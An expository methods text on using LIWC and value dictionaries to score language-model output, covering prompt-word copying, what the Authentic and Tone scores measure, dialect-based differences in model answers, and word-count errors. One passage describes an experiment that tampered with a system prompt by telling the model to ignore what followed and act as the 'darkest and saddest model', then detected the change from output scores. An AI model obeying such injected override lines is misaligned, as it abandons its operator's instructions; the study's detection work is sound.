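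These studies all examine what models produce. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) ask whether anything inside a model corresponds to the foundations or whether the output is only what Simmons called moral mimicry. In 14 open models, they found a separate direction for each foundation in the internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Pushing the activations along one of these directions steadily and predictably changed the model's answers to a moral questionnaire in 68 of 70 cases. The models therefore have something like a concept of loyalty, which word counts could not have established. A model could have this concept without valuing loyalty, since it would also need the concept to write a good satire of patriotism.

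### Separating repetition from expressed values

A high security score can come from words the model copied from the prompt, from the prompt's subject, or from a concern the model introduced on its own. Only the last is very useful as evidence about the model.

The ChatGPT experiment shows signs that the model copied words from its prompts. When the prompt was just the name of a value, "security" and "power", which are both value names and dictionary words, were among the most frequent value words in the replies. Replies about security contained 59% of all the security words when the prompts were questionnaire items, and 74% when the prompts were value names. The share for power rose from 45% to 64%, while the share for universalism, a word people are unlikely to repeat often, fell from 50% to 33%.

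Copying can't explain all the achievement words in the replies, though. The achievement items contained only one such word, while the 15 replies to them contained 179. Only five of those replies were to the item with that word, and each would have had to use it about 36 times for copying alone to produce the total. Most of the 179 words must therefore have come from the model elaborating on the subject. They still aren't evidence of a value, because the model was told to elaborate.

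The simplest control is to count hits that repeat a word from the prompt (or a close relative, such as "safety" for "safe") separately from all other hits. Reporting both counts keeps the information that deleting the repeated words would lose.

Rewording the prompt gives more information. Suppose the researcher in the quarry study asks one model three versions of the question and gets the results below, which are invented for illustration.

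| Question | Security words in the replies |
|---|---|
| Should our town let people swim in the old quarry? | 1.0% |
| What could go wrong if our town let people swim in the old quarry? | 2.1% |
| Is it safe for our town to let people swim in the old quarry? | 2.4% |

The second question raises the subject of risk without using a word from the security list, and the score rises by 1.1 points. The third question uses "safe" and adds another 0.3. About half of the 2.4% is therefore due to the prompt, mostly to its subject rather than to the model copying its words. The model produced the 1.0% in the first row without a hint. This split is rough because the second and third questions differ slightly in meaning, and testing several rewordings of each would be more reliable than testing one.

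Changing the wording of a prompt can change the position a model takes as well as the words it copies. *Framing the Narrative* swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", while keeping the question the same. Open-weight models switched sides on the issue in 16.9% of matched pairs, and closed models in 4.2%. Deleting "illegal" from the replies before scoring them would not correct for this, because the word has already changed the argument. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites evidence that the emotional tone of unrelated material in a prompt can also affect the content of the reply. The prompts in a value study should therefore match in tone as well as in vocabulary.

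None of these controls distinguish a model that supports the value it is writing about from one that opposes it, and the PVD counts positive and negative words alike. Replacing "Elaborate on" with "Argue against" in the prompt would show how much this matters for each value. If replies that attack tradition score as high on it as replies that praise it, a high score doesn't show that a model favors tradition.

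Experiments that assign identities to a model also need a prompt with no identity. If care words make up 40% of the moral words in liberal replies, 30% in conservative replies and 39% in replies with no identity, the model's default is close to its version of a liberal. Without the third figure, we would know the gap between the two identities but not which one the default is closer to. Liu and colleagues included a no-identity baseline. An irrelevant identity, such as "as a left-handed person", also helps, because it shows how much the replies change when the prompt mentions any identity. *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2024) instead gives questionnaires to a model under many random personas and averages the scores, on the theory that whatever remains constant belongs to the model. Researchers could average word counts the same way, though the result would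 depend on which personas they include.

Models also use certain words far more than people do, and *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether training on human feedback is one reason. If an overused word is on a value list, the model will score high on that value whatever the topic. Scoring each model on replies to routine requests, such as how to descale a kettle or sort a spreadsheet, gives a baseline for its word use. If one model uses twice as many self-direction words as another in replies about both the quarry and the kettle, the models differ in vocabulary rather than values.

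The remaining 1.0% of security words come from the model's answer to the plain question about the quarry. Some of these words come with the subject. Comparing the model with another one on the same question removes this part, but only if both answers are equally thorough. A better comparison would add answers from people asked to answer the same question in the same number of words. If they also use about 1.0%, the model's score reflects what the question calls for rather than a special concern for security.

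## Reading LIWC scores of model-written text

Researchers routinely use LIWC to compare a model's answers with people's answers to the same task. Some use the scores to help tell one source of text from another by its pattern of word use. Others treat the scores as a psychological measure, and take a high Authentic score as a sign that a chatbot is sincere. The first use needs much less evidence to support it than the second.

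### Comparing styles

In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to imitate the poems of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth and the tweets of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Each model wrote 300 poems per poet and 3,000 tweets per politician, from prompts that gave only the author's name and a topic. Newer models have since replaced all three. The table shows median scores on Authentic, LIWC-22's summary variable for unguarded, spontaneous writing.

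| Author | Original | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitman | 60 | 88 | 84 | 93 |
| Wordsworth | 26 | 81 | 78 | 91 |
| Trump | 18 | 27 | 10 | 16 |
| Obama | 19 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

The two poets' scores are 35 points apart, but each model's versions of the two scored nearly the same. The models seem to have used one generic poetic style for both men. The gap is reversed for Obama's tweets, where all three models scored below the original. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), model-written donation appeals also scored lower on Authentic than human ones, by .35 and .40 standard deviations in two studies. Whether model-written text scores higher on Authentic than human writing therefore depends at least partly on genre.

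The tweet scores are less reliable than the poem scores because the tweets averaged only 15 to 19 words, well below the length under which LIWC's developers advise scepticism. Trump's and Obama's tweets have the same median Tone, 20.23, probably because the typical tweet contained no emotional words and LIWC gave it a default score. GPT-4o's Obama tweets had a median Tone of 96.74, but in texts this short, one or two cheerful words might account for the whole difference.

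The published medians don't fully support Alsadhan's conclusion that the models were consistently more positive and more analytic than the originals. Gemini's Trump tweets had a median Tone of 3.20, far below that of Trump's own tweets. The models scored higher on Analytic only in the poems, and in the tweets GPT-4o and Gemini scored well below both politicians on that measure.

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared whole conversations between people with whole conversations between models. In the 248 human conversations, pairs of people role-played a dispute about a jersey bought online for a sick nephew. Pairs of models then acted out the same dispute, 250 times each for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now superseded. The models were given personality profiles that matched the range among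 the human participants.

The comparison used ten LIWC categories in two groups. Six had to do with negotiating strategy: insight, prosocial behaviour, affiliation, power, all-or-none words and politeness. The other four (money, Analytic, Authentic and Clout) had to do with disputes in general. For any two conversations, the researchers calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their category scores, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. A model's gap is then

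gap = | average divergence between two human conversations − average divergence between a model conversation and a human one |

The formula includes the first average because people also differ from one another. For the strategy words, two human conversations diverged by .179 on average, and the models' gaps ranged from .036 for Gemini to .046 for Claude. For the general dispute categories, the human average was .128, and the models' gaps ranged from .021 for GPT-4.1 and Claude to .053 for Gemini.

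The formula doesn't show whether a model used more power words than people or fewer. The gap can also be 0 when a model doesn't write like people. If a model produced the same slightly unusual conversation 250 times, that conversation could be as far from the human ones, on average, as they are from each other, and the gap would be 0 despite the lack of variety. The scores also need to be on a common scale before the formula is reused, because Money is a percentage of words, usually a small one, while the summary variables run up to 99 and could dominate the result.

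Kwon and colleagues also compared the negotiating strategies themselves, such as appealing to facts or to power. Claude's strategy words were the furthest from people's, but its strategies were by far the closest, with a gap of .018 compared with .102 to .125 for the other models. The word comparison is a fair account of vocabulary, but anyone who used it to judge how closely the models' negotiating strategies matched people's would have wrongly ranked Claude last.

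The newest evidence that models have stable habits of word use comes from *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, which covers 80 models, some as recent as GPT-5.6 and Kimi-K3. From 27,803 runs, the study estimated and removed the effects of the task and of the software that runs the agent. It then kept a feature only if the feature passed three tests:

- Averages from two random halves of a model's runs on a task had to agree closely (a corrected correlation of at least .7).
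- Differences between models had to carry over from one task to another (an average correlation of at least .3).
- At least 10% of the variance had to lie between models rather than between runs of the same model.

Of 318 features, including the 107 LIWC scores and agents' actions, 79 passed. So some word habits are characteristic of the model, but a researcher can't assume this of any particular LIWC category.

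### Noticing that a model has changed

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simple text measures would reveal that a company had replaced the model behind its service. Five OpenAI models each wrote a total of 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. The researchers scored the texts with an older LIWC dictionary of 6,400 entries and with other measures such as readability. OpenAI had withdrawn four of the five models by January 2024.

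Dima and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the full distributions of scores in two sets of texts. The test can detect a change in spread even when the averages match. The hardest cases were partial switches, in which both sets mixed text from an old model and its successor, but one set contained slightly more from the successor. These were the results for six measures with 22,000 texts in each set.

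| Measure | 10-point difference | 5-point | 3-point | 2-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Sentiment (VADER) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| Authentic | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Analytic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clout | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the test detected the difference. VADER is a sentiment dictionary with a few added rules, designed for social media. The test detected the difference more often using text length, which has no psychological content, than using any of the four summary variables. Similarly, when Alsadhan trained a program to separate imitations from originals, the most useful feature was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for another language model to predict.

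Developers can therefore use LIWC to detect changes in a model's output, but better methods exist, and LIWC needs thousands of texts. A change in scores also doesn't identify the cause, since a new system prompt or a lower length limit could produce it just as easily as a new model.

### Unequal answers to the same question

Zhou and colleagues used LIWC to look for unequal treatment. They gave seven models the same questions in Standard American English and in African American English, and asked them to explain each answer. The questions were 2,850 multiple-choice items from 57 school and university subjects and 1,333 logic problems. A language model converted them to African American English using 11 grammatical features. When the researchers had the questions converted back, 93.7% kept their meaning. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and five smaller open models from the Llama,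 Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, none of them current.

Explanations for the African American English questions contained more pronouns and more social, positive-emotion and perception words. The gap was widest when GPT-3.5 justified an answer it had already given. Social words rose from 16.5 to 22.4 per 1,000 words and pronouns from 13.1 to 18.9. For GPT-4, social words rose from 18.8 to 21.7 and pronouns from 16.7 to 19.5.

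The published figures for explanations written before the answer look unreliable. The gaps in all five LIWC categories are the same for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to one decimal place (for example, 1.6 for pronouns and 1.9 for social words). This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the figures should be checked against the raw data.

If both versions of a question mean the same thing, a consistent difference in the replies shows that the dialect affected them. Accuracy is much better evidence than word counts of whether users of one dialect get worse help. GPT-4 answered 80.4% of the humanities questions correctly in Standard English and 68.7% in African American English. These errors could account for part of the LIWC gap, since a model may well write differently when explaining a wrong answer. Comparing replies only on questions that the model answered correctly in both dialects would test this.

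Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra social and emotional words may reflect an emphasis on connecting with the reader. They also warn that the pattern could come from the training data and isn't firm evidence about the models' deeper workings. Readers could find the same words friendly or condescending, and LIWC can't distinguish the two.

### Why the category names can be wrong

LIWC scores can show that texts differ even if a category doesn't measure what its name says, for example if the "insight" list doesn't measure insight. If the lists were numbered instead of named, Alsadhan could still report that imitations of Wordsworth score far above the originals on one variable, Dima and colleagues could still detect a new model, and Zhou and colleagues could still show that dialect changes the explanations. These findings need the same word lists, comparable prompts and a difference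 too large to be due to chance.

One of Dima and colleagues' experiments shows that a score's name matters little for detecting tampering. They had Llama 3 70B, also superseded, write three sets of 3,000 book reviews. The first set used the ordinary system prompt. For the second, they added a line telling the model to ignore what followed and that it was the darkest and saddest model ever. For the third, the line said it was the brightest and happiest. The test distinguished all three sets by their VADER scores, where 1 is the most positive. The average was .58 with the ordinary prompt, .42 with the sad line and .48 with the happy one, so even the happy line made the reviews less positive. The score detected the tampering very well, but nobody could have worked out from it what the added line said.

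LIWC scores can help predict whether a model's answer is correct. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) applied LIWC to the reasoning that models gave when classifying classroom talk. High "insight" and low "causation" scores were among the markers that helped distinguish correct classifications from wrong ones. Someone going by the category names might have expected good reasoning to contain more causal words. If the pattern holds on new data, researchers can use it to flag doubtful classifications without knowing why it occurs.

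The names become a problem when a paper uses them to describe the model. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* sorts its surviving language features into four traits named talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Newer models score lower on "responsible". The study suggests that this is because training for agent work favours explicit planning over the social and emotional language of earlier models, but the trait's name makes the drop sound alarming. The "energetic" trait had almost no correlation with the models' self-reported extraversion (.07). This result doesn't support the label, but it doesn't refute it either, because models describe themselves so poorly.

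Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the words themselves, for example that one model writes "we" and "friend" more often. They can't do this with the summary variables, so it helps to know what the developers built those variables to detect.

### What Authentic and Tone were built to detect

Dima and colleagues describe the research behind each variable. Authentic came from five studies of deception: three on attitudes to abortion, one on feelings about friends and one involving a mock crime. Deceptive statements contained fewer references to the speaker and to other people, contained more negative emotion and were less complex. A high Authentic score roughly means that a text's word pattern resembles that of the truthful statements in those studies.

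The link has plausible explanations in human speakers. Someone inventing a story has less to draw on, may feel guilty and may prefer to keep themselves out of it. These explanations don't obviously apply to a language model. If a chatbot writes, "I remember how nervous I was on my first day at school, and how my brother held my hand," the sentence is false, because the chatbot never went to school, but it is full of references to self and others. It probably contributes more to a high Authentic score than "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain," which is true but has no such references.

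The imitation poems fit this explanation. Whitman and Wordsworth often wrote in the first person about what they had seen and felt, and the models scored higher on Authentic than either poet while describing experiences they had never had. Alsadhan's glossary defines Authentic as sincerity, honesty and personal disclosure, but only personal disclosure reasonably describes what a model can do to raise its score. GPT-4o scored 81 when imitating Wordsworth and 8 when imitating Obama, which would be implausible if the variable measured honesty.

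Even as a description of tone, the score needs to be compared with scores for human text. *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) compared human texts about various emotions with texts from six models. The models often scored above 90 on Authentic, which the study interprets as inflated and as a tendency to use overly self-disclosing language. But the human texts about fear and surprise scored 99, so a score of 90 would be low for at least those two emotions.

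A model's style is also easy to change. When Kleinberg and colleagues told GPT-4 to make its relationship advice sound human, its use of "I" and related words rose by 1.31 standard deviations and its Analytic score fell by 1.30. *PILOT* (Cisar, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) treats such qualities as settings, and steers a model's writing with a profile of LIWC-style dimensions, each with a target from 0 to 100. It is sensible to think of authenticity in generated text this way, less as a virtue than as an adjustable feature of style, like sentence length.

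A high Authentic score may still help predict that readers will think a person wrote a text, which matters to anyone worried about deception. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people to judge whether dating, job and hospitality profiles came from a person or a GPT-3-era language model. They were right only 50% to 52% of the time. They were more likely to attribute a profile to a person if it contained authentic or spontaneous words, but these words had no significant link to who had written it.

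Tone is based on about 1,000 online diaries written around the time of the September 11, 2001 attacks, when people were describing their own reactions to a shared disaster. A chatbot answering a question about bereavement will need words such as "loss" and "grief", which can lower its Tone score even if the answer is kind and hopeful. Clout is based on studies in which people of higher status said "I" less and "we" and "you" more, but a chatbot giving advice says "you" constantly because it is addressing the user.

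### From the words to the speaker

Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025), in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, used LIWC's Authentic and Tone scores to assess how chatbots respond to a young person worried about a suicidal friend. They put five prompts to three chatbots in spring 2023, then those five and two more to a larger group in summer 2024. Two trained school counsellors also coded the replies, including how much empathy they expressed. The table lists the chatbots that have LIWC scores. All these versions are long out of date.

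| Chatbot | Year | Words | Authentic | Tone | Empathy as coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 2023 | 606 | 26 | 77 | High |
| Bing Chat | 2023 | 406 | 38 | 38 | Medium |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 2023 | 500 | 27 | 64 | High |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 2024 | 2,198 | 60 | 63 | High |
| Claude 2 | 2024 | 1,126 | 47 | 58 | High |
| Gemini | 2024 | 461 | 24 | 80 | High |
| Copilot | 2024 | 990 | 32 | 32 | High |

Campbell and colleagues interpret high Authentic scores as a sign of sincerity, and argue that young people may be more willing to follow advice that seems genuine. The scores don't show which replies would seem genuine to young people, though the argument about advice may be right. In 2023 Bing Chat had the highest Authentic score, but it was the only chatbot whose empathy the counsellors coded below high, and the only one they did not find calm and supportive. In 2024 all four chatbots received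 the same empathy code, although their Authentic scores ranged from 24 to 60. These comparisons aren't a direct test, because empathy and authenticity are different, but they give no reason to think that Authentic captures what a counsellor would look for.

ChatGPT's rise from 27 to 60 on Authentic looks like the study's most striking LIWC result, but it may come from a change in the prompts. One of the questions added in 2024 asked for words the user could say to the friend. A good answer would offer lines such as "I care about you and I'm here for you", whose self-reference seems to raise Authentic scores, although "I" refers to the user and not the chatbot. Scoring only the replies to the five original prompts in both years would remove this problem. The change could also be luck, since there was only one set of replies per chatbot.

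Tone is also hard to interpret here. Copilot's low score might mean that its replies were bleak, or that they described warning signs and risks in more detail, which would be useful to a worried friend. The counsellors' other codes are far more helpful because they record whether each chatbot gave a crisis number and whether it addressed how serious the danger was.

The difficulty remains even with a dictionary designed to measure empathy. Kleinberg and colleagues used a list of 9,356 terms with empathy ratings to score 1,085 pieces of relationship advice written by people and 1,421 written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The human advice averaged 91.44 and the models' advice 88.58. This is a large difference (1.32 standard deviations), and the researchers conclude that the human language was more empathic.

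Kleinberg and colleagues also asked people to rate empathy, but only in advice by GPT-4o, so they did not check whether readers would agree that the human advice showed more of it. They suggest, based on the shift in LIWC categories, that a model told to sound human fakes shared feeling at the expense of concern for the other person. But readers' ratings of shared feeling and of motivation to help did not change significantly overall under that instruction. Asking GPT-4o directly for empathy, by contrast, raised the ratings on all three kinds of empathy measured, by .29 to .90 standard deviations.

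The suggestion about faked feeling relied on word patterns that earlier research had found in people's social media posts. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), a study of simulated personas that includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, sets out a way to test whether such a pattern carries over to models. It pools people and model-run personas in one regression:

LIWC score = *a* + *b* × test score + *c* × source + *d* × (test score × source)

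Source is 0 for a person and 1 for a persona, so *b* is the change in word use per test point among people, and *d* is how much that change differs among personas. If people with higher scores on a reasoning test use fewer negative-emotion words but personas with higher scores use more, *d* will be positive and the human interpretation won't transfer. A *d* that isn't statistically significant doesn't establish that the pattern is the same in both groups, because a small or noisy sample can hide a real difference. It is safer to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then check that the confidence interval for *d* excludes differences of that size or larger.

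## Why word counts miss meaning that depends on context

Even a category with a sensible name can count the wrong things, because a word's meaning depends on the sentence around it. "The mayor needs more power" and "The heater needs more power" each have five words, including "power". A dictionary with "power" on its power list scores both sentences at 20%, although only the first is about power in Schwartz's sense.

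### Wrong senses, negation and intensity

*Choosing the Right Words* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) measured how often such mistakes occur with LIWC's emotion lists. The lead researcher, H. Andrew Schwartz, is not the Shalom Schwartz who developed the theory of values. The researchers took 1,000 Facebook posts, each containing a word from the positive or negative list, and asked three people whether the word added to that emotion in its sentence. The majority said yes for 70.4% of the words. An annotator then recorded the cause of 100 of the failures.

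| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sense | 38 | "Play" a video, counted as positive emotion |
| Negation | 16 | "Don't be afraid to fail" |
| Wrong part of speech | 15 | "Come to the play tomorrow" |
| Wishing for the emotion | 6 | Wishing that everyone could be happy |
| Stem that matches an unrelated word | 5 | "Number", matched by "numb*" |
| Other | 24 | Sarcasm, memes, posts in other languages |

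The published counts add up to 104, so they are only approximate, but words with several senses or parts of speech clearly caused about half of the failures. Deleting the most ambiguous words from the lists raised the share of correct hits to 77.3% but also removed more than half of the hits.

Value dictionaries have the same problem. The PVD counts "different" as stimulation and "weak" as power, but Fischer and colleagues found both words in questionnaire items about other values when they ran the dictionary on them. The PVD therefore counts a stimulation word in "The two forms need different stamps", as it does in "My two sons need different adventures".

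Negation can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing its score. "I was happy there" and "I wasn't happy there" both contain four words and one hit for positive emotion. Checking for "not" just before a hit would miss many negations, because they are often further away. Hunter and Grant (2025), in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, give the example "I don't think I am upset", in which three words separate "don't" from "upset".

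Whether it is an error to count a word that appears in a wish depends on what the word list measures. Someone who writes "I wish I felt safe" doesn't feel safe, so counting "safe" as positive emotion would be wrong. But the sentence is strong evidence that the writer values security, so the word should count toward security in a value dictionary.

Word counts also ignore intensity. "Loyalty matters slightly to me" and "Loyalty matters enormously to me" get the same loyalty score. The judges in the Facebook study accepted "Happy New Year" as positive emotion, although Schwartz and colleagues admit it is a much weaker sign of happiness than "I feel deliriously happy". A stricter standard would have given a figure below 70.4%.

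### Whose value is it?

"I crave power" and "He craves power" get the same power score, but the second is weak evidence of what its writer wants. Ye and colleagues show how such errors can combine in a single text. In a case study, they compare the PVD with their own method, generative psychometrics, which uses a language model to read the text.

The PVD counted "friendly" and "goal" in the passage, but both words describe the writer's deskmate at school. It also counted "money" as a power word, though the passage only mentions picking some up. The writer expresses joy and hope about a teacher's praise and a good exam result. Both fit Schwartz's definition of achievement, the value the writer expresses most clearly, but the PVD missed it because the passage contains no words from its achievement list. Ye and colleagues chose this example to show the advantages of their method, and one case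 isn't enough to estimate how often the PVD fails this way.

A text can imply a value without naming it, as the teacher's praise does. "She drove all night to bring him soup" and "She drove all night to bring him papers" probably both score zero for care, though most readers would find more care in the first. Similarly, the quarry advice "Rope off the deep end and hire a lifeguard" is clearly about safety, but it contains none of the six words on the short security list from the job example. A chatbot that gives practical steps can therefore score lower on security than one that only talks about danger.

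### Mentioning a value without supporting it

A writer can name a value to reject it. The PVD counts one tradition word out of nine in both "Tradition is a good reason to keep the ban" and "Tradition is a poor reason to keep the ban". Newer methods try to tell such sentences apart. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes models trained on Reddit posts that classify the polarity of a value as well as its presence. In *Labels have Human Values* (2026), a language model rated how important each of Schwartz's values was to a piece of reasoning, on a five-point scale. A score of 3 meant "Mentioned but Not Important", and the study assigned a value to the text only if the value scored 4 or 5.

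Word counts also don't distinguish a writer's own views from quoted ones. "Obedience comes first, I believe" and "Obedience comes first, he wrote" get the same conformity score if "obedience" is on the list. Removing text inside quotation marks would help with some texts, but not with role-play. If a user asks for a tyrant's speech, the chatbot may write a page in the first person praising power, with no quotation marks.

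Irony can reverse the meaning of a sentence. "What a caring landlord: he fixed the heating in an hour" is praise, but the same sentence with "a year" instead of "an hour" is a complaint. The length of time is the only clue, and to recognize the irony, a reader needs some idea of how long landlords usually take to make repairs.

Trade-offs are a particular problem for research on values, because Schwartz's theory is about which values people put first. "I'd give up some freedom for safety" and "I'd give up some safety for freedom" state opposite priorities in exactly the same words, so any method that only counts individual words will score them the same, whatever its word list, weights or formula.

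### Comparing LIWC with human coding

The Facebook study checked only the words that LIWC had flagged, so it couldn't show how many emotional words the program missed. Measuring both wrong flags and misses takes two figures. *Precision* is the share of flagged words that are flagged correctly, and *recall* is the share of words the program should flag that it does flag.

*Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors* (McDonnell, Owen and Bantum, 2020) compared LIWC 2015 with trained coders on 165,754 words that 63 women with breast cancer had written in an online support group. The coders marked the words that expressed emotion in context. LIWC found 90.4% of those words, but it flagged 6.1% of all the words in the posts, while the coders marked 1.8%. Only 27% of the words LIWC flagged were ones the coders had also marked.

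A larger dictionary did not solve the problem, because the added words caught more false cases as well as more real ones. LIWC 2001, with about 2,300 entries, had a recall of .858 and a precision of .326. LIWC 2015, with nearly 6,400 entries, had a recall of .904 and a precision of .270.

Precision also depends on how much of the text is emotional, and McDonnell and colleagues expect it to be lower in less emotional text. LIWC 2015 wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the words that the coders considered unemotional. If that rate and its recall stayed the same in text where only 0.5% of words expressed emotion, such as a chatbot's explanation of a tax form, its precision would fall to about 9%.

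The forensic linguists Hunter and Grant found nearly the opposite pattern with LIWC-22. They tested it on 2,771 words by eight users of a white nationalist forum, because police and security researchers often run LIWC on extremist writing. They checked by hand the words LIWC counted in 15 categories, then searched for words it should have counted but didn't. The table compares the two studies on the categories they share. "Affect" is LIWC's broad category for positive and negative feelings and judgments.

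| Category | Support group: precision | Support group: recall | Forum: precision | Forum: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affect | .270 | .904 | .964 | .608 |
| Positive emotion | .211 | .928 | 1.000 | .611 |
| Negative emotion | .373 | .810 | .969 | .585 |
| Anger | .375 | .695 | 1.000 | .417 |

The studies used different standards as well as different texts and LIWC versions. The support-group coders asked whether the writer was expressing emotion, and marked the word that captured it most acutely. If a sentence contained two emotional words, LIWC could lose precision for counting both. Hunter and Grant asked whether a word had the meaning that the category requires, which is an easier test to pass, so a precision of .964 doesn't mean that 96% of the hits revealed the writer's own feelings. However, they counted a miss when LIWC's list contained a word but not its near-synonym, which lowered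 recall.

Many of the forum misses came from gaps in the lists. The power list has "battle" but not "fight", and "loser" but not "lost". The affect list has "regret" but not "sorry", and it contains a misspelled racial term that can't match the correct spelling. A few other misses occurred because LIWC-22 can match phrases. LIWC-22 counts "you mean" as a phrase about thinking, so it no longer counts the "you" as a social word. Overall, LIWC found 61 of the 134 power words that Hunter and Grant thought it should have found, a recall of .455.

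LIWC's precision was lowest for auxiliary verbs, at .496. It counts "have" as an auxiliary even when it is the main verb, as in "have a rebellious attitude". Hunter and Grant worry that this makes the Analytic score unreliable, since the research behind it used auxiliary verbs and prepositions. The error is less serious if the original studies miscounted the same words in the same way, because their findings were then based on the same flawed count. It matters more when the new texts use "have" differently from the old ones.

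An error-free word count can still miss most of what a researcher wants to measure. LIWC counted "they", "them" and related words without error, finding all 87. Researchers have used these pronouns to measure "othering", the habit of treating outsiders as a hostile group. But the pronouns made up 1% to 5% of each user's words, while direct references to out-groups made up 2.6% to 7.3%.

Eight forum users are far too few to establish LIWC's general error rates, and the anger figures are based on only 24 words. Hunter and Grant reasonably argue that even a few clear failures show that users need to check the program. However, the two studies together show that error rates from one kind of text don't reliably predict error rates in another. Yeh and colleagues note a similar problem in depression research, where the direction and stability of LIWC's markers vary with the genre, the sample and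 how researchers obtained the text.

Agreement with human coding also depends on what the coders are looking for. In *A multi-method phenotypic study of sex differences in pragmatic language in autism*, Landau, Brooks and colleagues (2026) compared word counts with hand coding of autistic and non-autistic people's stories and conversations. The two methods agreed best on how often people used emotional words, and less well on how conversations worked. Even for emotion, the researchers wrote their own word lists, because LIWC-22's affect category includes words such as "dork", "hazy" and "welcome".

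Human readers don't always agree either. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators chose the main Schwartz value in 1,000 short Russian texts. Each text had two annotators, who picked the same value 62.4% of the time. *Whose Values?* criticises the common assumption that every text has a single correct value label. So a dictionary's value label isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from one reader's. Disagreement between readers is a weaker explanation for LIWC's low precision in the support group, where the two main coders agreed closely (a kappa of .80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

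### Why chatbot replies can make the errors worse

These studies all used text written by people. Scoring chatbot text probably avoids some of the errors, since chatbots rarely misspell words and are seldom sarcastic unless asked to be. But they also write a great deal about values they aren't expressing.

A refusal often names the harm it rejects, so "I can't help you threaten or hurt your neighbour" contains the same hostile words as a threat. If a dictionary puts positive and negative words about care in one list, the refusal scores high for care, and many readers would agree with that, but on a list of hostile or angry words it makes the chatbot look aggressive. Excluding refusals solves only part of the problem, because ordinary answers contain warnings too. A cautious model may well use more words about violence than a careless one because it warns people against violence more often.

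Balanced answers cause a different error. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Some residents will worry about danger, and others will care more about freedom. Both views are reasonable." The reply mentions security and self-direction but doesn't rank one above the other. If it explained the first view with "danger", "threat" and "warning" and the second with only "freedom", an ipsatised score would put security well ahead. The chatbot still wouldn't have taken a side, and may just have needed more words to explain the risks. Balanced answers like this were common when Röttger and colleagues stopped forcing models to choose on a political test.

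Chatbot replies also repeat phrases more than text from many different people does. One person's habit of writing "I'm mad about it" has little effect on the total across a thousand writers, but a model that often opens with "That's a powerful question" may add a misleading power word to hundreds of its thousand replies.

### Do the errors average out?

LIWC's developers argue that a stray "mad" does little harm in a long text, and that 10,000 words give far more reliable results than 100. To test this reply, suppose a researcher flags every chatbot reply that contains a word from a care list. At the level of whole replies, recall is the share of replies expressing care that the list flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of the other replies that it flags by mistake. Then

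share flagged = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Suppose two models both express care in 30% of their replies, and the word list has a recall of .60 for each. The false-positive rate is .05 for model A but .20 for model B, perhaps because B ends many routine replies with "Take care!"

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that express care | 30% | 30% |
| Correctly flagged | 18% | 18% |
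| Wrongly flagged | 3.5% | 14% |
| Total flagged | 21.5% | 32% |

Model B appears to express care about one and a half times as often as model A, although the two models express it equally often. Collecting more replies would make the researcher more certain of this wrong answer, because it reduces random error but leaves the false gap of 10.5 percentage points in place. With 200 independent replies from each model, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 2 to 19 points. With 20,000 from each, it would run from 9.6 to 11.4.

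Unequal errors can also reverse a real difference between models. If model A expressed care in 40% of its replies and nothing else changed, the list would flag 27% of all model A's replies. It would still flag 32% of model B's, even though model B expresses care less often.

The developers' reply is much stronger when the error rates are equal. If both models had a false-positive rate of .05, and A expressed care in 40% of replies and B in 30%, the list would flag 27% and 21.5%. The measured gap would be 5.5 points instead of the real 10, but the models would be in the right order, and a large sample would make the difference clear. Equal rates are plausible for two large groups of people writing in the same setting, but much less so for two chatbots from different companies, each with its own stock phrases and way of refusing.

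A repeated phrase can badly distort word counts even in a very large sample. Back, Küfner and Egloff ran LIWC on messages sent to more than 85,000 American pagers on the day of the September 11 attacks, and reported that anger rose steadily from morning to night. Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, searched 280,074 of the messages for anger words and found 16,624. Of these, 35.9% came from one pager, which kept receiving an automatic request to reboot a computer. Each request contained the word "CRITICAL", which LIWC counted as anger.

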